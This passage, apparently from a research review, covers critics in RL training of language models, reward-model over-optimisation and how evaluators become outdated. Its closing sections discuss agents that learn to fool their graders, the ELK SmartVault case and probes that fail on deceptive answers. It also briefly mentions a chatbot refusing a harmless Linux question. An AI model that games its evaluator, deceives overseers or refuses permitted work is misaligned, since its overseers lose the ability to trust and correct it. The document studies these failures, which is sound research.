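The last term is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. In the maths example, the estimates were 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with an average of 0.6 and a final reward of 1. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.26. The error in the average contributes 0.16 of this, and the variance contributes 0.10. A critic that output 0.6 at every step would have a loss of only 0.16 on this answer, even if the rising estimates were exactly right.

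Even with this penalty, accurate estimates do better than flat ones over many answers. If the true chance of success at some point is 0.2, four out of five answers that pass through it will fail, and an estimate of 0.2 has the lowest average loss across them. So the penalty leads to flat estimates only if the critic also has trouble telling one point from another. Li and colleagues found evidence that it does. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so the critic represents them similarly, and an update at one position pushes its neighbours' estimates in much the same direction.

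Their remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. The critic still gives an estimate for every token. At the three main positions, its error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. On seven maths tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6%, up from 37.6% with ordinary PPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model's average rose by 2 points.

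The placement of the positions seems to matter as much as their number. With three random positions, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Most of the benefit also disappeared with 16 or more positions. The variance penalty applies to any three estimates, so it can't explain the poor result for random positions. A more likely explanation is that random positions can fall close together, and neighbouring positions give similar updates.

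### Hiding unfinished answers from the critic

Training programs cut off answers that exceed a length limit. The reward for a truncated answer is a poor measure of the quality of its reasoning, so engineers often leave such answers out of training. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that leaving them out of the critic's training as well as the actor's can produce a model that almost never finishes its answers.

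Suppose a model finishes half of its answers, which earn an average reward of 0.6, while the truncated half earn 0. The expected reward is 0.3. If the critic learns from all the answers, its estimate is 0.3, and finished answers have an average advantage of 0.3, which encourages the model to finish. If the critic learns only from finished answers, its estimate is 0.6. Their average advantage is then 0, so nothing encourages the model to finish. Zhou and colleagues prove that with an accurate critic of this kind, the expected update for a prompt $s$ is the gradient of

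$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{finished}]$$

where $R$ is the reward. A model that finished one answer in a hundred and got that one right would have a perfect score by this standard.

They compared the options on coding problems, using a 9-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When neither the actor nor the critic learned from truncated answers, the reward for finished answers rose, but the model eventually left nearly all its answers unfinished. When both learned from every answer, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Letting only the critic learn from truncated answers worked best, but performance still dropped suddenly near step 160.

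Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining instability to prompts whose rewards vary widely. Suppose the critic correctly estimates an average of 50 for two prompts. Answers to one prompt score either 49 or 51, and answers to the other score either 0 or 100. The critic's error on a single answer is 1 for the first prompt and 50 for the second, so the second causes updates about 50 times as large, even though both estimates are already correct. As the critic improves, this noise makes up more of its updates.

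EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four smaller ones, so when the training program shrinks an oversized update, fewer other answers lose influence. Its best scores were higher than ordinary PPO's by 1.9 points on coding, 1.5 on AIME problems and 3.7 on questions that required searching for information. Those comparisons used one run per method and task. Across repeated runs of the coding experiment, none of three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of three runs that only hid truncated answers from the actor did.

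### What training loses without a critic

Dropping the critic, as most developers now do, avoids all these problems. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the mean $\bar r$ of its group, measured in standard deviations $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the correct first half of a failed proof is penalised as much as the mistake that follows. When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that critic-free methods match or exceed PPO in practice.

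GRPO also has to generate several answers to each prompt and wait for the slowest. Other critic-free methods generate only one answer and compare its reward with the average for the whole batch, but then failing a very hard problem counts as much against the model as failing an easy one. Shen and colleagues tested two such methods on their 35-billion-parameter model. Both improved and then declined. Their best average scores were 70.4% and 67.4%, compared with 80.9% for training with a critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also describes a critic that matches or exceeds group-based methods with one answer per prompt. Its estimates can't go outside the range of possible rewards. Because the critic is needed only during training, engineers can show it the reference answer, though this helped more on some tasks than others.

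### Small critics and critics that reason

Training a critic as large as the actor takes a lot of memory and compute, so Liu and colleagues tried much smaller ones. Adding a second small critic barely helped when both started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, because their estimates were nearly identical. They then trained each critic on a different share of the answers to each prompt. This made the estimates differ enough for averaging to help, though adding more than two critics brought little further benefit. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters could not reliably guide a 14-billion-parameter actor, but two could. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the actor scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO, and training used over 20% less memory than ordinary PPO. Part of the gain may come from two changes to the actor's training that depend on how much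 the critics disagree.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that ordinary critics need more computation for each estimate. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to evaluate one fixed actor, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate. They also cite a theoretical result that some value functions are probably too complex for a network of any practical size to compute in a single pass. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't prove that ordinary maths problems are among them.

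Their critic reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons about them in writing, and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate. The critic's reward is $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the actual outcome and $\hat v$ is its rating divided by 10. These critics did improve with size. The reasoning critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

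General ability wasn't enough to make a good critic. OpenAI's GPT-5, given the same prompt without further training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, against 0.051 for the trained critic, which had only 8 billion parameters. A strong model may correctly rate a solution as on the right track but fail to predict whether this particular actor can finish it.

### When is a critic worth its cost?

Several of these studies compared an improved critic with GRPO or a modern variant of it. The tests differ between studies, so only the two scores in the same row can be compared.

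| Study | What the critic does differently | Actor's parameters | GRPO | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Pretraining and a separate λ | 32 billion | 38.9% | 48.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Learns at a few spaced positions | 8 billion | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Shan and colleagues | Reasons before scoring | 8 billion | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | Pretraining on varied answers | 35 billion | 76.4% | 80.5% |
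| Shen and colleagues | Pretraining on varied answers | 397 billion | 85.1% | 87.3% |

The largest gain may not carry over to other set-ups. When Shan and colleagues tested Yuan and colleagues' method, it beat GRPO by only 0.2 points. In the 35-billion-parameter experiment, the critic also helped choose prompts of suitable difficulty. Without this selection, the score was 79.0%, so better prompts account for about a third of the gain. The extra time and computation required also vary. Shen and colleagues report 27–40% more time per training step than GRPO, while the reasoning critic uses about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO.

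Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs and found that the better choice depends on the batch size, the number of answers used for each update. A critic reduces the noise in an update but can bias its direction. Larger batches average out noise but not bias. The researchers describe how closely an update from a batch of $B$ answers points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by

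$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the score the method would reach with unlimited data, and $\nu$ measures its noise. Suppose PPO has a $c$ of 0.8 and a $\nu$ of 100, while GRPO has a $c$ of 1.0 and a $\nu$ of 400. With 100 answers per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.45. With 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.98. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 430 answers per update. This formula closely matched measurements in two simulated control tasks, but Wei and colleagues did not measure $c$ or $\nu$ in language models.

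Their language-model results followed the same pattern. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led with 1,024 and 4,096. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. At large batch sizes, GRPO's advantage was clearest against versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's intermediate estimates. Li and colleagues used 256 answers per update and Shen and colleagues used 512 or 1,024, so their critics might have gained less with larger batches.

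A critic can still reduce total computation when each answer takes a lot of computation to generate. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

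## Why do reward models misjudge the policies they train?

A critic predicts the reward model's score, so even a perfect critic reproduces the reward model's mistakes. Many of these mistakes appear only during the policy's training, as its answers become less like the ones annotators compared. Those answers often came from an early version of the policy.

Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A reward model can fit these comparisons by scoring longer answers higher, and the data contains no answers long enough to show that extra length stops helping at 400 words. A policy trained on these scores may write 900 words where 200 would do. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to overrate apologies.

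The change in the policy's answers alone would make the reward model overrate some answers and underrate others. Optimisation skews these errors towards overrating, because the policy learns to write more of the answers that the reward model overrates and fewer of those it underrates. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 300 plans also tends to pick overrated ones, but it starts afresh with each decision, whereas training changes the policy itself and so affects every later answer.

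### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before the reward model's errors do harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they called the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

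The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4 in the reinforcement learning curve. The gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and drops to 0.8 when $d$ is 10. Beyond a $d$ of about 12, the policy is worse than before training. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-$n$ curve more strictly. They chose it using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to 60,000.

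Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, and training on more comparisons also helped. A policy five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it acted much like stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from answers moving outside the reward model's training data. Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of each extra point reflects better quality, so a higher score still means a better answer on average.

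Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation persists across all these methods.

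### How many comparisons does a policy need?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. First, if answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that moves by $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best of those $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of $2M$ draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $2M$.

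The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which justifies doubling the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. When they added noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels, the rule still explained about 95%. However, they only selected or reweighted existing answers, and left tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

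Their theory also helps explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. In the proof, the reward model gives every unfamiliar answer an average score, and the policy's gain then levels off instead of falling. For the gain to fall, the reward model must give unfamiliar answers high scores without good evidence.

### Forecasting what a policy will exploit

Engineers often respond to over-optimisation by editing the reward model, for instance to penalise length, but they usually have to train a policy to find out whether the edit works. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found a way to predict much of an edit's effect. They began with policies already trained for 600 steps, whose answers contained on average about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. The reward model overrated these answers by about 0.7 standard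 deviations compared with two stronger reward models.

Let $f$ be a feature of an answer, such as its number of headers, and $\Delta r$ the amount by which the edit changes the answer's score. The predicted change in the feature's average is

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the training, and the covariance compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers have ten headers and two have none, and the edit lowers the scores of the first two by 1. The covariance is −2.5, so headers should become rarer. If the answers with headers are also longer, answers should become shorter too, although nobody set out to change the reward for length.

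After 200 more steps, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes where it agreed across the starting policies, and it explained 82% of the changes. These results exclude two of the eight edits, which made 30% and 48% of answers reach the length limit. Wang and colleagues had set the rule for such exclusions in advance.

The covariance was also used to predict which edits would most reduce the overrating. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, though the ranking of three realistic upgrades held. A short trial run can therefore favour the wrong edit.

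### Ten policies and ten reward models

If a reward model's mistakes depend on which answers it scores, improving the policy and the reward model separately may not be enough. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *It Takes Two*, using the language model LLaMA2-7B and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They made ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality by varying the amount of fine-tuning data, up to 10,000 examples for the policies and 100,000 comparisons for the reward models. They then used PPO to train each policy with each reward model, and had GPT-4 grade the resulting answers from 1 to 10.

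Results improved with better policies and better reward models, then levelled off. Unfamiliar prompts did not seem to be the cause. On the prompts for reinforcement learning, the policy kept 96% of its usual performance, and the reward model could still tell the dataset's good answers from its bad ones.

The researchers next examined how the reward model judged the policies' answers. The best and the fifth-best policy each answered 1,000 prompts, and people with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model disagreed with them on 35% of pairs in the paper's abstract and about 40% in its main text. An appendix supports the higher figure, reporting 60.5% agreement, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

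The change in the answers may not have caused all the disagreement. The appendix lists the policy's performance as 66.1 and the reward model's as 5.24, but the headings are probably swapped, since GPT-4 graded policies out of 10. If so, the reward model's accuracy on its standard test was 66.1%, and its agreement with people was only about 6 points lower on the policies' answers. Most of the errors would then reflect a reward model that was weak to begin with.

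When Lu and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, agreement was still 60.4%, and they conclude that larger models do not solve the problem. However, on the same reading of the table, the larger reward model's standard accuracy was only 1.5 points higher, so the experiment can't show what a much better reward model would do.

### Filtering prompts with SEAM

Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts that had led to disagreement and trained again, which significantly improved the results. To avoid the need for human judges, they devised an automatic measure called SEAM, short for seamlessness. For each prompt, it adds up a set of bad answers $r$, weighting the size of each misjudgement by the probability that the policy writes that answer:

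$$\text{SEAM} = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{prompt})\; \epsilon(r)$$

Here $\epsilon(r)$ is how far the reward model scores the bad answer above a known good one, or zero if it ranks them correctly. A bad answer that the policy writes 10% of the time and the reward model overrates by 2 contributes 0.2. One overrated by 5 contributes only 0.005 if the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts.

Lu and colleagues tried three sources of bad answers. GPT-4 wrote deliberately poor ones, a search program found good answers to similar but different questions, and an attack program altered the wording of answers until the reward model scored them too highly. GPT-4's answers worked best, and the attack program's worked worst, probably because they were garbled text that the policy would almost never write.

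Removing the worst 20% of prompts by this measure improved the results by 4.5%, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference. Keeping those prompts and adding training examples based on them for both models worked about as well as adding examples for every prompt.

SEAM may not measure the fit between a particular policy and reward model very well, though. In practice, it replaces each probability with the average log-probability per token, because long answers would otherwise barely count. Log-probabilities are negative, and unlikely answers have more negative ones, so the worst prompts are now those with the lowest scores. Taken literally, this gives the most weight to bad answers that the policy is least likely to write, which is the opposite of what the definition is meant to do. The worst 20% of prompts also overlapped by 64–72% between different pairs of models, compared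 with the 20% expected by chance. SEAM may therefore mostly find prompts that any of these reward models would misjudge, which would still make it useful as a filter.

### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum accuracy at 60–75% and argues that nobody has shown that a good reward model score leads to a good chatbot. It calls this problem *objective mismatch*, a term from research on agents with world models, where engineers train the world model to predict accurately but use it to earn reward.

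In RLHF, the mismatch involves three activities with separate goals. The reward model learns to match annotators' choices, the policy learns to raise the reward model's score, and the finished system is then evaluated by people or on benchmarks against other standards. Lambert and Calandra give the example of a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Direct preference optimisation combines the first two activities, but the resulting system can still fail to do what users want.

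*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compares two existing reward models by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. Nemotron-70B was more accurate than Skywork-27B on five of six tests for evaluators, including RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it was worse.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2 | Policy's score on WritingBench |
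|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 38.5 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-27B | 67.7 | 50.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-70B | 85.2 | 35.2 | 56.2 |

On these two policy benchmarks, training with the more accurate reward model left the policy slightly worse than before. The accuracy tests mostly use a fixed set of answers, but training depends on correctly comparing the policy's own answers, which may be much closer in quality.

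### When a small change in reward changes everything

A slightly wrong reward model can lead to very different behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best policy changes with the reward function. If each reward changes by at most $\epsilon$, each action's optimal value changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, changing rewards by up to 0.01 shifts values by at most 0.1, so an action that led all others by more than 0.2 remains the best.

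If two actions tie, however, even a tiny change in reward can decide between them. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives 1 point to a sound derivation and 1 point to a lucky guess with an invented justification. A tiny penalty for length could make the guess the better choice every time. Xu proves that the best policy can change abruptly wherever several actions tie, and that it changes smoothly where there is a single best action both before and after the change in reward. Engineers can also use these abrupt changes deliberately by adding a small bonus for the behaviour they want.

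Another remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. Suppose two answers have equal scores and the frozen copy gives each a probability of 50%. If an error raises one score by 0.01, that answer's probability rises to only 52.5% with a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the RLHF objective, but to above 99.9% with a $\beta$ of 0.001. The drawback of this stability is that the policy keeps producing some worse answers.

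Xu's theorems describe the best possible policy, which a training run may never reach. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most changes in behaviour were roughly proportional to the changes in reward, and the initial response did not depend on the KL penalty. So the jumps are a better guide to where long training could lead than to the first few hundred steps.

### Updating the evaluator along with the policy

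The most direct remedy for outdated comparisons is to collect new ones from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

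In the earlier example, with $d$ at 10, four stages would raise the gold score from 0.8 to 6.3. This is an extrapolation, which Gao and colleagues expect to fail if the stages become too short.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* tests the idea of updating the evaluator directly. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and a fixed evaluator may give them nearly equal scores. If the policy moves 1% of its total probability from an answer scoring 0.6 to one scoring 0.8, its expected score rises by 0.002. If both answers score 0.8, the same move gains nothing, so training on these scores doesn't favor the better answer.

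The evaluator in DynamicRubric consists of two models. The *generator* reads the prompt and several answers from the current policy, then writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The *verifier*, which does not change during training, applies the criteria to each answer. The answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

In one case, two answers estimated the angular momentum of a hurricane. Before training, the generator's criteria covered things like format and whether the answer used a formula. Both answers met all of them, and each scored 15. After training, the criteria covered the physical quantities and how the answer estimated them, and the better answer scored 53 while the other scored 24.

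Two rewards train the generator. The first favours criteria that divide the policy's answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all do. The second reward depends on whether scores from the same criteria reproduce the known ranking of a separate set of answers, called anchors. The anchors are necessary because reversing every yes-or-no judgement would leave the first reward unchanged but favour the worse answers.

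To compare current with outdated data, the researchers first trained a generator on the original policy's answers and used it to train an improved policy. They then continued training the generator on either the new policy's answers or the original policy's. The new answers improved it more, and the old ones sometimes made it worse. When they trained the new policy further, the updated generator improved results on all four benchmarks, while the old one brought smaller gains.

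This is good evidence that an evaluator can become outdated, but it covers only one further round of training. The method takes about three times as many GPU-hours as training with a simple rule-based reward. In the main comparison, it raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2 from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% when a much larger model wrote the criteria without reading the answers.

### When the labels are wrong

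New comparisons correct a reward model only if the people or models that label them judge well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, and Aouad and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels showed that they do limited damage. Collecting more labels doesn't remove systematic mistakes. Suppose annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will score the confident answer 0.85 higher, and a million more labels will only make that figure more precise. As the policy becomes more confident, retraining on its latest answers will give the reward model the same preference again.

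Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what people label as good and what they actually want. Their gold score is correct by definition, so the labels can't be systematically wrong. Wang and colleagues' measure has a similar limit, because it can't detect an error that the stronger reward models share with the weaker one. An annotator's choices alone may not reveal the error either, for the reason that Mindermann and Armstrong gave about Maya's cigarettes: the same choices fit both a mistake and a genuine preference. (A policy may also learn to produce answers that mislead the people who rate them.)

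In DynamicRubric, wrong anchor rankings would reward criteria that favour worse answers. The anchors may matter less than this suggests, since removing them lowered the generator's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%. The generator's existing judgement was probably mostly right. If so, its blind spots matter more, and the paper warns that repeated optimisation can amplify them.

AI models also judged the main policy benchmarks, so those benchmarks may have some of the same blind spots. The trained policies also improved on mathematics and coding problems, where checking against a reference answer can reveal a confident mistake. Medical or legal advice may have no reference answer, so engineers would need evidence other than the same annotators' opinions, such as a record of what happened to people who followed the advice.

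## Does an agent that optimises an evaluator learn to fool it?

A policy can over-optimise an evaluator without having any motive. A chatbot may write 900 words because long answers scored well in training, even if it has no representation of the reward model. A more capable system might learn what its evaluator rewards and choose its actions to get a high rating. Alignment researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such systems and whether they would fool their evaluators.

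### An actor that cares only about its grade

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, criticised designs in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. For example, engineers who want as many diamonds as possible might train a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and build an actor whose only goal is a high estimate. Turner calls this *grader optimisation*.

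The first premise of Turner's argument is that the actor aims for a high estimate from the grader, so it values making diamonds only as a way to raise that estimate. The second is that the grader greatly overrates some plans. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans, and no realistic amount of training could make a grader reliable on all the plans an actor might consider. The third is that, as in a search through a world model, the highest scores will go to plans that the grader overrates. The fourth is that the actor is capable enough to find such a plan.

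The actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader. The argument does not depend on diamonds, so it applies whatever the engineers meant the grader to measure. Turner was about 95% confident that engineers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that they will fail even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

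An actor can fool its grader without the physical interference that wireheading involves. For example, engineers could define the grade as the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan after long thought. The actor can't tamper with Einstein, because he is dead, but it can still search for a plan that would have misled him.

Turner's argument applies only to agents that have the grader's output as their goal. Using a grader during training is different, because the scores change the network, and what the network ends up pursuing depends on what those changes taught it. Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. He would gain from tricks that deceive her only if he cared about her judgement. When friends start chatting about a video game before class,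 the son who cares about working hard foresees that he will daydream through maths, so he walks away. He does this because he wants to learn the maths, without searching for the plan that would earn the highest rating, even from himself.

### Are wrongly learned values any safer?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a search for high grades is dangerous but asked what the alternative was. Something has to give the boy his values, and that process can go wrong too. The mother might raise a son who values difficulty, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse marks. Engineers might accidentally reward an AI system for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. Even with no grader to fool, the system would then pursue the wrong goal just as effectively, and might later fill the world with clear quartz.

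Shah also argued that any strong search depends on a robust evaluation somewhere. Considering only three plans isn't safer in itself, because some process picked those three from a vast number. Even a system that really values diamonds has to judge borderline cases. If a slight impurity would make its factories more efficient, it must decide whether the product still counts as a diamond, and its search for efficiency will keep leading it to cases where its concept of a diamond is weakest. A grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the particular actor it grades can't exploit its errors.

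Turner answered that errors in values do less damage than errors in a grader. Turner describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. An agent that lost one of them, such as a habit of adjusting plans to yield more diamonds, would still make some diamonds. But if a grader badly overrates a single plan, an actor that is looking for that plan can ruin everything. Shah replied that a missing influence was never the main concern, and that an influence favouring pictures of diamonds is much worse because the agent will use all its planning ability to pursue them.

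Turner is probably right that it matters whether an agent looks for errors on purpose or comes across them by accident. How much safer an agent is if it only comes across them by accident depends on how common misleading plans are, and human history isn't very reassuring. Readers of Turner's essay pointed out that people with ordinary values reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies, and that an AI system might do as much thinking as a whole society. Turner replied that persuasion by other people causes most such cases, but became somewhat more worried about the rest.

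However, Shah and Turner both expected that the systems people actually trained would mostly have goals of their own, even if graders helped to train them.

### Foreseeing a deception

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related point about agents that judge predicted states by their present values, such as the one Everitt and colleagues describe, which gains nothing by changing its reward function. An agent that values diamonds would reject a plan to hack its own diamond counter, because its world model predicts that the vault would be empty and that the agent would falsely believe it held diamonds. People reason the same way when they refuse a pill that would make them falsely believe their family is safe.

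This protects an agent only from deceptions it foresees, and only if the evaluator has access to what the world model represents. Some world models output just a video of the future, so an evaluator that scores the video may never receive the information that the vault is empty.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about this gap. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. As in the racing agent, a model trained on human judgements scores the predictions, and a search picks the sequence of actions whose predicted footage scores highest.

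Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the sequence would score well. The predictor could hardly have forecast that footage without representing the theft in some form. A search for good-looking footage is enough to find such a sequence, even if no component intends to deceive anyone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the predictor's information about the theft to the human raters.

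An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad.
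- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. A search guided by the human simulator therefore again selects for plans that fool people.

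Mistakes by the human labellers favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong in a consistent way, the translator matches 980 labels and the simulator can match all 1,000. Without those mistakes, both could match every label.

Better-informed labels may also fail to favour a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state over one that simulates a person. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, secretly exploits one of a hundred software flaws and then labels the result correctly. An observer who checked only three other flaws would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates this observer would score lower. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred, and it would still miss any trick that no person would think of. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats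 several proposed solutions by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then depend on the internal state without translating it.

### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned these arguments into theorems. They count an answer $y$ to a question about some fact $Y$ as honest if the agent, given its observations $o$, considers no other answer more probable:

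$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for all } \hat y$$

The first theorem covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes during training. Any agent that earns the most reward possible, however its environment changes, must simulate the evaluator. The second theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss a subtle bug in harder code. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward during training, so a training method that doesn't favour one over the other may produce either.

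This result does not establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. It also does not rule out methods that examine more than an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the agent's internal workings. They assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty de Blanc raised of translating between world models would be an additional problem.

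A similar ambiguity arises when researchers look inside a model. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier fitted to a language model's internal activity, to detect whether a statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted on tasks where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In those tasks the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the data used to fit the probe can't show which of the two it tracks. When the task is to deceive, the prescribed answer is the false one, so a probe that ranks true answers above false ones 90% of the time ranks prescribed answers correctly only 10% of the time.

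Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train on easy questions or without labels. They argue that earlier tests were too favourable, for instance because the data had no feature that stood out more than truth. On datasets without these advantages, no method was reliable, and combining methods only partly helped.

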